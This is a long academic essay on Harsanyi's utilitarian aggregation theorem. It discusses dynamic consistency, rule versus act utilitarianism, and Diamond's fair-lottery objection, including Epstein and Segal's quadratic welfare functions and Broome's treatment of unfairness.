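Prettenthaler (2008), in *Catastrophic Risk and Egalitarian Principles for Risk Transfer Mechanisms*, explains why it is hasty to conclude that egalitarians can't stick to their plans. He imagines a society of two people that faces a 5 per cent risk of disaster and will decide on transfers once it knows whether the disaster has happened. One plan gives them expected utilities of 525 and 970, and no other plan gives the worse-off person a higher expected utility. But if disaster strikes, the plan leaves them with 1,000 and 400, when transfers could give each 500. An egalitarian who chose the plan for its expected utilities will then want to abandon it.

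An egalitarian can avoid this by maximising the expected value of the worse-off person's utility in each final outcome. She then plans from the start to make the transfers after a disaster, and has no reason to change her mind later. Her ranking satisfies the expected utility axioms, so it also meets Hammond's conditions on trees. But she has to give up ex ante Pareto. In the example with S and T, she gives Ann and Bob an expected utility of 0.58 each when both could have 0.67. She also has to reject individualistic consequentialism, because the expected utility of whoever turns out worse off depends on how people's fortunes are correlated. Hammond's and Myerson's theorems therefore allow an egalitarian to equalise expectations if she lets the timing of a decision matter, or to equalise final outcomes if she sometimes chooses what is worse in expectation for everyone.

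Myerson's second theorem is more favorable to the first kind of egalitarian. It replaces linearity with concavity, which requires only that planning ahead never leave anyone with a lower expected utility than waiting would. It also assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that removing unchosen options doesn't affect the choice. With Pareto optimality, these conditions permit both utilitarian and egalitarian choice functions. Timing can then change the result, but in a passage that Prettenthaler quotes, Myerson says it would never cause a dispute, because everyone would agree that planning ahead is better. Ann and Bob would both prefer 0.67 to 0.58 beforehand, but once S has arisen, Ann has reason to complain about a plan that gives her nothing.

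### Keeping to an earlier plan

If equality is the aim, S considered alone calls for an equal split. Hammond's consistency condition requires the same split when S arises in the middle of a longer tree, so Ann and Bob would violate it by carrying out the plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen disagrees. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), he defends resolute choice, which means adopting a plan and then following it, even in some later decisions that one would make differently if one faced them afresh. Hammond names him as one of the few critics who have really understood the theory.

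The case for resolute choice is that it can make both people better off. Ann and Bob can each expect 0.67 if they can rely on each other to keep to the plan, but only 0.58 if they know they will start again when S or T arises. The disposition to reconsider therefore makes both of them worse off by the standard they used to choose the plan. Ann's complaint in S is also weaker because the plan gave her an equal chance of getting 1.33 in T or nothing in S.

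Hammond replies that a person who has reached a node faces only what lies ahead. T can no longer happen, so an earlier recommendation about S no longer matters unless the resolution itself matters ethically. If it does, he says, we should include making and keeping resolutions in the description of the outcome. Giving everything to Bob to fulfil a plan would then be a different outcome from giving him everything when there was no plan, and a norm could treat the two differently without being inconsistent.

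In the 2022 paper, Hammond distinguishes planned from actual behaviour. A plan may change as the decision maker moves through the tree, and he thinks plans are typically inconsistent. But at each node only the next move counts, and he defines actual behaviour as the moves that the current plan recommends at the current node. This definition makes actual behaviour consistent.

That definition moves the disagreement to the consequentialist condition. Suppose Ann and Bob reconsider at every node. They each get an expected 0.67 if they can bind themselves beforehand and 0.58 if they have to wait. They can reach the same lotteries in both cases, so they violate consequentialism. A resolute pair gets 0.67 either way, but in the middle of the tree it does something it would not do if S were the whole problem. Someone who wants to equalise expected utilities has to reject either consequentialism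 or consistency, and McClennen would reject consistency.

I think Hammond has the better of the argument when one person's resolution serves no purpose after the uncertainty has resolved.

 

The case is different when other people have relied on the plan. Bob may have turned down other opportunities because he expected everything in S, and breaking the agreement would then wrong him. Machina's example of a parent who tosses a coin to choose between two children raises a similar question about whether chances that have passed can still matter.

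### How far consequences can stretch

Hammond gives the same reply, that outcomes can include more, to those who reject consequentialism altogether. He quotes a 1987 passage in which Sen says that consequentialism demands taking consequences into account and ignoring everything else. Sen agrees that descriptions of consequences should often include the actions people perform and the rights they violate. But he thinks that however broad the description, there can still be a gap between evaluating consequences and judging acts by duties that are sensitive to consequences.

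Hammond denies that there is a gap between a ranking of outcomes and a rule for choosing. If a judgement about duty depends on something that the description of an outcome leaves out, he would add it to the description. He also accepts that the evaluation can depend on who is making it, because the world might be better if people held themselves to higher standards than they hold others. He admits that this turns consequentialism into a tautology, as the philosopher Bernard Williams had recognised. He thinks the doctrine has meaning only once someone specifies what counts as a consequence, and he would rather argue about that than about the doctrine. He offers to replace the word "consequence" with "assessment".

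The admission is more damaging than Hammond suggests, because his proof needs the same outcome to appear in different trees. Hammond can defend Erna, the dinner guest who won't take the last piece of fruit, by treating "taking an apple and leaving an orange" as a separate outcome. But the unrestricted domain condition then requires a norm even for trees that end in that outcome without ever offering an orange, which is impossible. The proof of transitivity moves outcomes between larger and smaller sets of options in the same way. If descriptions of outcomes include rejected options or earlier plans, many of the trees in the proof describe impossible situations.

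Hammond could answer that an ethical theory should cover impossible cases too, much as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk defend combining any outcome for Ann with any outcome for Bob. But it is easier to imagine an unusual combination of fruit than to decide what Erna should do if she could leave an orange that isn't there. The derivation is strongest where a modest description of outcomes includes everything that matters. Sen's critics of consequentialism deny that such a description is generally enough in ethics.

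Widening must also fit the individualist conditions. Hammond acknowledges that his theory excludes non-welfarist ethical views by assumption. In the interview he suggests that rights should matter only so far as they benefit the people who have them, and that an adequate measure of well-being would include that benefit. The council can then count the trespass as a loss to the farmer and weigh it against the villagers' need for water.

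Suppose a councillor refuses to trespass on one farm even to prevent others from trespassing on five similar farms. To represent her refusal as maximising a sum, Hammond would have to assign a much greater loss to a farmer when the council trespasses. His definition of welfare allows this, since it depends on what the decision maker ought to do. But the farmers may suffer equally whoever crosses their land, in which case the larger number would measure the council's duty instead of the farmer's loss.

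## From a ranking to what one ought to do

Hammond would represent the councillor's refusal to trespass by assigning a larger number to the farmer's loss. The councillor could instead keep the original number. She can agree that five trespasses are worse than one, accept the ranking of outcomes as complete and correct, and still deny that it determines what she may do. Moving from "better" to "ought" requires a further premise, such as the claim Broome calls teleological, that the pursuit of good entirely determines how people should act.

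Harsanyi doesn't think reason alone can supply a premise linking the ranking to what one ought to do. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, he disagrees with Kant that anyone who listens to reason must obey the commands of morality. He thinks rational argument can establish only conditional instructions, which apply to people who already want to act in ways an impartial and sympathetic observer would approve. These people still have to decide how to use the ranking, and Harsanyi advises them against choosing the best act case by case.

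### Three ways to use one ranking

An act consequentialist always chooses the best available lottery. If Harsanyi's theorem supplies the ranking, the best lottery is the one with the highest weighted sum. A rule consequentialist uses the ranking to select rules and then judges acts by those rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) names George Berkeley as arguably the first rule consequentialist. He wrote in 1712 that the good of mankind should guide the framing of a rule, but that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule". A deontologist first rules out the acts that violate a constraint and can then use the ranking to choose among the rest.

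In the dispute about the water pipe, an act consequentialist who ranks by total utility votes to cross the farmer's land, and a deontologist may vote to go around it. A rule consequentialist has to ask what would happen if councils took land whenever doing so raised total utility. Farmers who expected this might stop improving their fields.

Even "choose the best" is ambiguous when someone doesn't know what her acts will lead to. McCarthy discusses a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A patient has a minor complaint, which drug A would partly cure. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill him, but the doctor can't tell which is which. Suppose a partial cure is worth 0.9, a full cure 1 and death −100. Drug A then has an expected value of 0.9, and B and C have −49.5 each. The doctor should give A, although she knows that another drug would do better. Anyone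 who judges acts by their actual outcomes has to say that she ought to give B if B is the cure.

McCarthy defends that verdict by adapting an argument of Thomson's. A pharmacist who knows that B is the cure tells the doctor "You ought to use drug B", and he seems to be right. McCarthy answers that the doctor learns from this remark that B would cure the patient, which changes her probabilities and makes B the best lottery. Jackson himself concluded that there are many oughts, corresponding to the different probabilities people might use. McCarthy finds this unsatisfying, because a doctor who asks what to do wants one answer, but he doesn't think this problem forces anyone to judge by what an omniscient person would know.

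### Constraints under risk

Moral constraints also become harder to apply when consequences are uncertain. Many people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track where it will kill one, but wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley with his body. Some deontologists explain the difference by causal structure, since only pushing saves the five by means of the man's death. McCarthy imagines someone driving a truck across the bridge that will either miss the man and deliver aid elsewhere, or knock him off and so save the five.

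If every act with some chance of producing the forbidden causal structure is wrong, hardly anything is permissible, but if only acts certain to produce it are wrong, a 99.9 per cent chance is acceptable. Judging the act by whether the truck actually hits the man gives the driver no guidance beforehand, just as learning afterwards which drug was the cure wouldn't help the doctor choose. Judging it by the driver's reasons replaces causal structure with intentions as the test. McCarthy thinks the most principled option is a threshold, on which driving is wrong if the chance of hitting the man is high enough. But a threshold suggests that the deontologist is weighing the violation against the benefits, which a constraint was supposed to rule out.

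Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raise a further difficulty for someone who faces several decisions. Suppose a councillor will accept up to a 10 per cent chance of violating a right, and two unrelated projects each carry an 8 per cent chance. She may approve either project, but approving both carries a chance of about 15 per cent (1 − 0.92²), so she may not carry out a plan made up of two decisions that are each permissible. She could minimise the probability of any violation instead, but Hammond's continuity condition excludes that policy.

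### Harsanyi's rule utilitarianism

Act and rule utilitarians both want to maximise social utility, but Harsanyi points out that they do so under different constraints. A strategy assigns an action to every situation a person might face. An act utilitarian takes everyone else's strategy as fixed and looks for the strategy of her own that would produce the most social utility. A rule utilitarian looks for the strategy that would produce the most social utility if every rule utilitarian followed it, and takes as fixed only the strategies of people who aren't rule utilitarians.

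Harsanyi (1977), in *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory*, rejects Richard Brandt and David Lyons's earlier argument that act and rule utilitarianism are equivalent. One reason to think they are equivalent is that a rule can include exceptions, and following a rule that permits a breach whenever a breach would do more good seems to amount to act utilitarianism. Harsanyi disagrees because rules affect how well people coordinate, what they expect of one another and what incentives they have.

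He illustrates coordination with a vote. A thousand voters strongly favour a measure and 800 people will vote against it, so it needs 801 votes to pass. Voting is a minor inconvenience. An act utilitarian who favours the measure will vote only if she expects exactly 800 other supporters to vote, since otherwise her vote makes no difference. That is very unlikely, so most supporters stay at home and the measure fails, possibly with disastrous results. Rule utilitarians must all follow the same strategy. If they can't leave the decision to chance, either everybody votes or nobody does, and it is better if everybody does.

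In a 1980 paper Harsanyi gave a starker example, in which all thousand voters favour the measure and it passes only if every one of them votes. He thought an act utilitarian would vote only if she was reasonably sure that the other 999 would. The blog post *Consequentialism and voting* disputes this with a calculation. Suppose voting lowers each person's utility by 1 unit and passing the measure adds 2,000 in total. If the other 999 vote, her vote raises the total from −999 to 1,000, a gain of 1,999. If any of them stays at home, her vote lowers the total by 1. If p is the probability that all the others vote, she should vote when 1,999p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/2,000. So she should vote even without being reasonably sure of the others, unless she is almost certain that at least one of them will stay at home.

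The same costs and benefits also make the example with 800 opponents less favourable to Harsanyi. The totals below leave out the opponents' cost of voting, which never changes.

| Supporters who vote | Chance that the measure passes | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| All 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Each with probability 0.835 | 0.998 | about 1,160 |
| Exactly 801 | 1 | 1,199 |

When all thousand vote, 199 of the votes are unnecessary. Rule utilitarians who could randomize would do better if each voted with a probability of about 0.835. An act utilitarian who expected the others to do this couldn't improve on it by doing something else, because at the best shared probability, a tiny change by everyone leaves the expected total the same. Since the voters' situations are identical, a change by one person makes no difference either.

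But if act utilitarians expect one another to stay at home, each has reason to do the same. A commenter on the post found another bad pattern in the example that requires every vote. With these numbers, each person votes with a probability of about 99.2 per cent, so nearly everyone takes the trouble to vote and the measure almost never passes. The post's author is tempted to say that ideal agents must aim for the best pattern, but concedes that standard decision theory doesn't require it. Harsanyi's voting examples therefore show that act utilitarians may fail to coordinate, a weaker conclusion than his.

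### Promises and rights

Harsanyi thought the main advantage of rule utilitarianism was its effect on expectations and incentives. Suppose Bob promises Ann a payment worth 5 units of utility to her for work that lowers her utility by 4 and raises his by 10. Once she has done the work, Bob meets a stranger to whom the same money would be worth 6.

- If Bob pays Ann, the total is −4 + 10 − 5 + 5 = 6.
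- If he gives the money to the stranger, it is −4 + 10 − 5 + 6 = 7.
- If Ann foresees this and refuses to work, and Bob still gives the money away, it is −5 + 6 = 1.

An act utilitarian in Bob's position breaks the promise, unless the damage to trust from this one breach is large enough to matter. A rule utilitarian asks which rule about promises would produce the most utility if everyone knew it. A rule that allowed Bob's breach would lead people like Ann to turn down such work, so the best rule permits only rare exceptions. Harsanyi answers the equivalence thesis in the same way, since adding an exception to a rule changes what people expect. The example assumes that Ann looks after her own interests. If she were a perfect act utilitarian, she would do the work for nothing.

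Harsanyi defended rights in the same way. Jonathan Riley, in the volume edited by Fleurbaey and colleagues, quotes him as calling act utilitarianism "a super-Machiavellistic morality" because it would allow people to infringe any right for a small gain in utility. Harsanyi would allow society to override a right only in very special cases where fundamental interests are at stake. But when drawing up the code, he would accept a very small reduction in liberty for a substantial reduction in inequality. Riley thinks the best code would give some set of equal rights absolute priority over competing values, and argues that this requires modifying Harsanyi's expected utility theory.

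Harsanyi also thought that a duty to maximise in every choice would be too demanding. Someone who wants to read a novel would have to ask whether the time could do more good elsewhere. Harsanyi therefore assigned a value V to having a free choice, and permitted choosing an option worth W₂ over a better one worth W₁ if W₂ + V is at least W₁. If volunteering is worth 10, reading 8 and free choice 3, reading is permissible. This is puzzling as a comparison of two acts, because a person who freely chooses to volunteer also enjoys the freedom. It makes more sense as a comparison of moral codes. A code that requires volunteering yields 10, and one that leaves her free to read yields 11.

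### One person's act and everyone's rule

Even if a society of rule utilitarians would do better, McCarthy doubts that this makes them right about what one person ought to do. In the voting example, each rule utilitarian reasons as if her choice settled what the others will do. The others will vote if and only if she does, because they all reason alike, but her vote doesn't cause theirs.

McCarthy compares this with Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if she expected the chooser to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An open box contains $1,000. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because that is strong evidence that the million is there. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what the closed box contains. McCarthy favours causal decision theory and thinks Harsanyi has built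 something like the evidential theory into his ethics.

His other objection concerns commitments that people later have reason to abandon. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, someone offers a fortune to anyone who intends, at midnight, to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness. The money depends only on the intention, so by the afternoon there is nothing to gain from drinking. McCarthy thinks the puzzle shows that an advantage in committing to an act doesn't make it rational to perform the act later, and he suspects rule utilitarians of the same mistake. McClennen, who defends carrying out earlier resolutions, would disagree.

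Harsanyi could reply that he is evaluating moral codes. Weymark explains in *Harsanyi, John C.* (2013) that, in Harsanyi's theory, people first choose a code cooperatively and then pursue their own interests within its limits. They can establish a code by teaching it, enforcing it and blaming those who violate it. Ann's knowledge of the code causes her to work for Bob, so this benefit doesn't depend on evidential reasoning. The reply is less helpful for a voter whose ballot is secret. If she knows that 900 other supporters will vote, the code still requires her to vote even though her vote achieves nothing.

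McCarthy suggests another possible defence, based on von Neumann and Morgenstern's view that game theory should replace decision theory when a result depends on other people who reason as the agent does. McCarthy thinks this will not persuade readers who follow Brian Skyrms, who extends decision theory to such cases. The defence also requires a cooperative game, in which players can bind themselves to a joint strategy, because in a noncooperative game each player takes the others' strategies as given, just as an act utilitarian does.

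An act consequentialist may also ask why someone should follow the best rules when doing so does harm. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, consequentialism, and the demands of morality*, says that following the best rules "though the heavens fall" is no more plausible than doing justice though the heavens fall. Harsanyi's exceptions for emergencies cover the most dramatic cases, but not that of Bob, who can produce a total of 7 by breaking his promise and only 6 by keeping it.

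### What makes an act right, and how to decide

Act consequentialists can accept much of what Harsanyi says about rules without accepting rule utilitarianism. In *Act-utilitarianism*, Bales (1971) distinguishes an account of what makes acts right from a procedure for deciding what to do. He argues that critics overlook this distinction when they find act utilitarianism impractical or derive paradoxes from attempts to apply it. Similarly, the best investment is the one that will return the most, but an investor who buys an index fund may do better than one who tries to find it.

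Railton uses a similar distinction to answer the worry that morality alienates people from their commitments, their feelings and one another. His sophisticated consequentialist aims to lead a life with the best consequences but isn't committed to any particular way of making decisions. A father who calculates whether comforting his daughter is the best use of an hour may comfort her badly, so he has a consequentialist reason not to calculate.

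In *The Alienation Objection to Consequentialism*, Baker and Maguire call a theory alienating if accepting it keeps people from participating properly in an ideal such as friendship, integrity or community. If those ideals have real authority, they are counterexamples to consequentialism unless its defenders can explain that authority or explain it away. A consequentialist of the kind Railton describes can explain why being a loyal friend is useful, but his friend or daughter may still object that he would regard loyalty as a mistake if it stopped being useful.

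Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should recommend a decision procedure dominated by rules, but warns that denying those rules any role in what makes acts right can be problematic. If the best disposition for Bob is to keep his promises, he acts on it when he pays Ann, but an act consequentialist must say that he acts wrongly, because giving the money to the stranger would have done more good. Harsanyi avoids that verdict by making the rules part of the standard of rightness.

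Replacing actual utility with expected utility doesn't by itself provide a usable procedure. The philosopher Fred Feldman argues that utilitarians who worry that their theory is impractical should not turn to expected utility. To calculate it, someone would need a probability and a value for every possible result of every available act.

In 1991 Frank Jackson used expected value to answer Bernard Williams's objection that impartial maximising undermines people's devotion to their own projects and to those close to them. In McCarthy's summary, Jackson replied that such devotion often maximises expected value, even if everyone's well-being counts equally. Suppose Alice can spend an evening helping a friend or a stranger. She could do the friend 5 units of good, and she knows him well enough to have a 90 per cent chance of succeeding. She could do the stranger 10 units of good, but has only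 a 30 per cent chance of understanding what he needs. The expected values are 4.5 and 3, so she should help her friend. Alice must also consider the time and effort that deliberating takes, the difficulty of coordinating with others, what people have come to expect of her, and whether she will stay motivated.

Jackson's argument supports loyalty only while these facts favour it. Michael Smith's chapter *Consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (2009) describes Bloggs, who can give $100 to his child or to a stranger. Bloggs believes that the stranger would gain slightly more and that the consequences are otherwise identical. Maximising expected value therefore requires him to give the money to the stranger. Anyone who thinks Bloggs may favour his child needs a principle other than maximising an impartial sum.

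Smith thinks the objection is best understood as a claim about what would happen if many people tried to maximise impartial value. They would give up the projects that make their lives worth living, and everyone would be worse off. An act consequentialist can agree and advise people not to try to maximise. This advice answers the worry, but it doesn't make it right for Bloggs to favour his child.

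### When a group has to choose

So far, one person has held the ranking and acted on it. In 1954 the economist James Buchanan objected to attributing a preference ordering to society at all. He was responding to Kenneth Arrow's proof that no voting method satisfying a few plausible conditions always produces a consistent social ranking. Buchanan argued that only individuals have values and make choices, and that calling a group rational or irrational treats it as a being separate from its members. He also didn't regard cycles in majority voting as a failure, because shifting majorities let a community try one alternative and later replace it with another.

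Harsanyi can accept Buchanan's point, since he uses "social" preferences to mean one individual's judgements about social welfare. But his theorem doesn't resolve disagreements between several such individuals. Suppose a council must fund a clinic, a school or a road. The clinic gives three residents, Ann, Bob and Cara, utilities of 2, 0 and 1, the school gives them 1, 2 and 0, and the road gives them 0, 1 and 2. Each of three councillors thinks a different resident has the most at stake, and gives that resident a weight of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each.

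| Councillor's main concern | Clinic | School | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Bob | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Cara | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

All three councillors satisfy Harsanyi's premises. Yet majorities prefer the clinic to the school, the school to the road, and the road to the clinic, so whatever the council chooses, two of its three members would prefer something else.

In 1977 Sen distinguished judging social welfare from reaching a collective decision. Someone judging welfare can use everything she knows about how much each person would gain or lose. A committee needs a procedure that its members can accept even when they disagree about those gains and losses. A majority vote records only which option each member prefers. Transitivity is a reasonable requirement for one person's judgements about what is better, but it is less clear why a series of votes by people with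 different judgements should satisfy it.

The councillors could average their weights and add up the residents' utilities again. They would need a reason to give each other's judgements equal weight, and averaging wouldn't rank any project above the others here, because each of the three has a total of 1. They would still have to pick one, perhaps by drawing lots.

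## Whether a fair coin toss can be worth choosing

If several options are equally good, Harsanyi's premises imply that drawing lots between them is as good as picking any one of them. Diamond (1967) objected to this in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a short comment on Harsanyi's 1955 article. In one version of his example, a hospital has a single kidney, and Ann and Bob need it equally and would benefit equally. Giving it to Ann is A = (1, 0), with her utility first, and giving it to Bob is B = (0, 1). A and B are equally good. Diamond thought a fair coin toss between them was better than A, because it gives Bob a "fair shake".

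If A and B are equally good, independence rules out a fair coin toss between them being better than A. As McCarthy points out, A is the same as the lottery ½A + ½A. Replacing one A with the equally good B makes no difference, so ½A + ½B is exactly as good as A. The totals are also equal, since A totals 1 and the toss gives each of the two people an expected ½.

This kind of replacement often seems harmless. Segal's *Randomization and Fairness* describes a game show on which tails wins the contestant a locked box and heads sends $1,000,000 to the schools of one of two counties. A contestant indifferent between the counties should not care which one would get the money. But in the hospital case, replacing B with A takes away Bob's only chance.

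Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, show that the toss and A are still equally good if we replace independence with statewise dominance, a slightly weaker principle. Under this principle, one option is at least as good as another overall if its outcome is at least as good however the uncertainty resolves. The outcome of the toss is exactly as good as A however the coin lands, so each option is at least as good as the other.

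Ex ante Pareto, however, does not rank the toss against A, because the toss is better for Bob and worse for Ann. (Everyone here agrees that the coin is fair; disagreement about probabilities is a separate problem.) Diamond can therefore keep Pareto, unlike the critic of the fruit proof who wanted Ann and Bob to share the same luck.

### What it costs to rank the toss higher

Multiplying expected utilities instead of adding them gives Diamond's verdict. A and B each score 0, and the toss scores ½ × ½ = 0.25. But suppose Ann wins the toss. The hospital still has the kidney, giving it to her still scores 0, and another toss scores 0.25. Under this rule, the hospital should therefore toss again, and the same is true after every toss.

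Favoring the toss also has a drawback that doesn't depend on repetition. The product gives (1, 0) the same value as (0.5, 0), which violates Pareto, but adding 1 to each person's expected utility before multiplying fixes this. A and B then score 2 × 1 = 2, and the toss scores 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Suppose that arranging a toss delays the operation and reduces the recipient's utility to 0.9. The toss then scores 1.45 × 1.45, or about 2.10, which is still higher than A. Yet it is certain to end in (0.9, 0) or (0, 0.9), each of which scores only 1.9. The hospital would be choosing an option sure to turn out worse than A by its own ranking. Bradley and Stefánsson construct a similar case with three people in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*. Someone who thinks fair chances matter may accept this, since people do spend time and money on fair lotteries.

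### Epstein and Segal's alternative to the sum

Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, keep most of Harsanyi's premises. Each person's ranking satisfies the expected utility axioms, and the group ranking is a continuous complete ordering that satisfies ex ante Pareto. They drop independence for the group and put two conditions in its place:

- Mixture symmetry: if L ∼ M, then αL + (1−α)M ∼ (1−α)L + αM.
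- Randomisation preference: if L ∼ M, and L is better for someone while M is better for someone else, then ½L + ½M ≻ L.

Mixture symmetry is the principle that if A and B are equally good, then a two-thirds chance for Ann and a two-thirds chance for Bob are also equally good. Preferring one of these chances would contradict the judgement that Ann and Bob have equally strong claims. Independence implies mixture symmetry but is incompatible with randomisation preference.

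Epstein and Segal prove that a group ranking meets all these conditions exactly when a certain kind of quadratic function of people's expected utilities represents it. For two people the function has the form

W = aU_Ann² + bU_Bob² + cU_AnnU_Bob + dU_Ann + eU_Bob.

The social ranking must place one lottery above another if it gives someone more utility and no one less. If two lotteries rank equally but at least one person prefers one of them, the ranking must place a fair coin toss between them above either one.

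A quadratic function satisfies mixture symmetry because the expected utilities move along a straight line as α changes, and the function's graph along that line is a parabola or, in special cases, a straight line. If the two ends are equally high, the graph is symmetric about the midpoint between them. With the simple product, for instance, a chance α for Ann scores α(1−α), which is 2/9 when α is one third or two thirds and highest when α is one half.

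A critic could ask why symmetry should apply only to mixtures of two lotteries. Suppose swapping the probabilities of any two out of three equally good lotteries never mattered, and two of the three could be the same lottery. Then every mixture of A and B would be equally good, and tossing a coin between them would be worthless. Epstein and Segal answer that including A or B twice destroys the balance between the two.

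Epstein and Segal's functions can come as close to Harsanyi's sum as one likes. One family has the form k(U_Ann² + U_Bob²) + 2U_AnnU_Bob, with k at least 0 and less than 1. At k = 0 this is twice the product. At k = 0.8, A and B each score 0.8 and the toss scores 0.9. As k approaches 1, the function approaches the square of total utility, which ranks positive totals just as the total itself does. Treating people alike in this way requires a common zero as well as a common unit, so it must make sense to say that Ann is twice as well off as Bob. Mongin and Pivato add that if Sen is right that these utilities need not measure welfare, his objection applies to Epstein and Segal as much as to Harsanyi.

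Giving up independence also changes the ranking of sure outcomes. The product ranks (0.5, 0.5) above (1, 0), whereas equal weights would tie them. It also ranks (0.5, 0.5) for certain as equal to the toss, so it cannot represent the view that ending up equal is better than having had equal chances. Mongin and Pivato describe a rule by Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler that can represent this view. The rule evaluates an option by the lowest of several weighted averages, and with suitable weights it scores equal shares at 0.5, the toss at 0.4 and A at 0.3. But equal shares and the toss give each person the same expected utility, so scoring them differently violates Pareto indifference. The rule also violates independence.

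### Whether to toss again

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) imagines a mother with one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. If her daughter wins and her son asks for another toss, on the grounds that his mother prefers tossing to giving his sister the treat, she can reply that he has had his chance. *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* summarises Machina's general argument as being that later preferences should follow from earlier ones by taking into account any risk already borne. Choices made before and after the toss will then coincide.

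Epstein and Segal use the same idea. After the coin has landed, they evaluate each option together with what would have happened if it had landed the other way. The table assumes that Bob would have received the kidney if he had won.

| After the coin lands for Ann | Chances from the start (Ann, Bob) | Product, looking only ahead | Product, counting the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Ann the kidney | ½, ½ | 0 | 0.25 |
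| Toss again | ¼, ¾ | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Give Bob the kidney | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |

Bradley and Stefánsson also point out that a second toss would give one person a three-quarters chance overall. This reply depends on the assumption about Bob, because if the hospital would have tossed again whoever won, the chances stay even and the second toss is pointless but not unfair.

Epstein and Segal's own example involves money as well as health. The winner of a toss gets a unit of health worth 10. There are also two units of money to allocate, and a person values one at 2 and both at 3. The planner wants the product of the two people's utilities to be as large as possible. The best plan is to toss for the health and split the money, which gives the winner 12 and the loser 2. Once someone has won, a planner who looks only ahead will give the loser all the money, because 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. Before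 the toss, each person expects 7 if the planner will keep to the plan, for a product of 49. If she would keep to it after one result but not the other, their expectations are 7.5 and 6, for a product of 45.

Counting chances that have passed violates Hammond's consistency condition, unless the description of the outcome includes the first toss. Bradley and Stefánsson think that toss might still matter because having a chance is good for a person, even one who goes on to lose, and abandoning the result would take this benefit away. They also mention that the winner may have acquired a right to the good. That explanation seems closer to what the mother has in mind, since another toss would take something from her daughter.

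### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi answered Diamond in 1975. According to Segal's summary, he argued that a lottery doesn't produce an equal allocation, because one person still gets the kidney and the other gets nothing. Harsanyi also argued that judgements about social welfare should meet the ordinary standards of rationality. Sen replied that this begs the question, because Diamond's example is meant to test whether those standards include independence.

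Harsanyi asked why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature", and this question is harder to answer. Ann's and Bob's genes are already a matter of luck, as is much of what has happened to them since birth.

Epstein and Segal agree that it makes no difference whether the chance is natural or artificial. On their view, a toss is an improvement only while the options are equally good, and an earlier chance event may have determined whether they still are. Suppose surgeons could swap organs without risk or cost. When someone's kidneys fail, society could leave him ill or choose a healthy person at random and force an exchange. A utilitarian who counts only the resulting health has to be indifferent between the two. Epstein and Segal can say that the illness was already a lottery and that holding another would make things worse.

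They concede that their theory doesn't determine when the process starts. Suppose two people differ only in eye colour and one of them must go to war. If a rule has always been in force that green-eyed people go first, the chance assignment of eye colours was already a lottery. Without such a rule, a toss may be better. This weakens their reply to Harsanyi, because anyone who wants to give Ann the kidney outright can claim that she won some earlier lottery. To exclude such claims, one could require that a rule already connected the earlier event with the kidney, but this requirement is a judgement about fair procedure and doesn't follow from the quadratic function.

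### Unfairness as part of the outcome

In *Weighing Goods*, Broome keeps independence and counts unfairness as part of the outcome, as a harm to the person who suffers it. If the hospital gives Ann the kidney without a toss, Bob goes without it and is also treated unfairly, whereas if he loses a toss he only goes without the kidney. Suppose the unfairness lowers his utility by 0.2. Giving Ann the kidney without a toss then leads to (1, −0.2), which totals 0.8, while the toss leads to (1, 0) or (0, 1), which each total 1. The toss is better, and all of Harsanyi's premises can still hold. Once Ann has won, giving her the kidney is fair, so the hospital has no reason to toss again.

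Broome's proposal requires the unfairness to be bad for Bob. If the unfairness made the outcome worse without being worse for anyone, two outcomes could be equally good for everybody but not equally good overall, which would violate Pareto indifference. A hedonist who thinks Bob will never find out how the hospital decided can't count the unfairness as a harm to him. The proposal therefore needs a theory of well-being on which people can be worse off without feeling it.

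As with Erna's apple, someone has to decide which differences between outcomes count. Broome distinguishes two outcomes only when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other, so independence rules out preferences only if we already have a view about which preferences are rational. Like Hammond's theory, the theorem also requires a ranking of impossible options, in this case a lottery that makes Ann certain to win a fair toss.

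### Equal chances and fair treatment

Suppose the hospital has two doctors who are equally likely to be on duty. One would give the kidney to Ann because he dislikes Bob, and the other would give it to Bob because she dislikes Ann. Each patient has an even chance, as with a coin toss. If the outcomes record only who gets the kidney, this arrangement and the coin toss are the same lottery, so any ranking of lotteries must rank them equally. Epstein and Segal's functions also assign them the same value. Yet leaving the decision to whichever doctor is on duty seems much less fair than tossing a coin.

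Epstein and Segal quote a judge who had this kind of unfairness in mind. After a shipwreck in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped to throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat without drawing lots. At his trial, Judge Baldwin said that drawing lots would have put people with equal rights on an equal footing, and that nothing else could "guard against partiality and oppression".

If the chance itself is what matters, a ranking of lotteries can take it into account, but then independence, a premise of Harsanyi's theorem, is false. Someone who takes this view has to accept that the arrangement with the doctors is as good as the toss, or find another difference between them.

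Broome can treat being denied a kidney because of a doctor's dislike as a different outcome from being denied it because of a coin toss. The theorem still holds, with utilities that reflect how the hospital treats people as well as who receives the kidney. But it doesn't determine how bad the unfairness is, which the hospital needs to know if a fair procedure would delay the operation.

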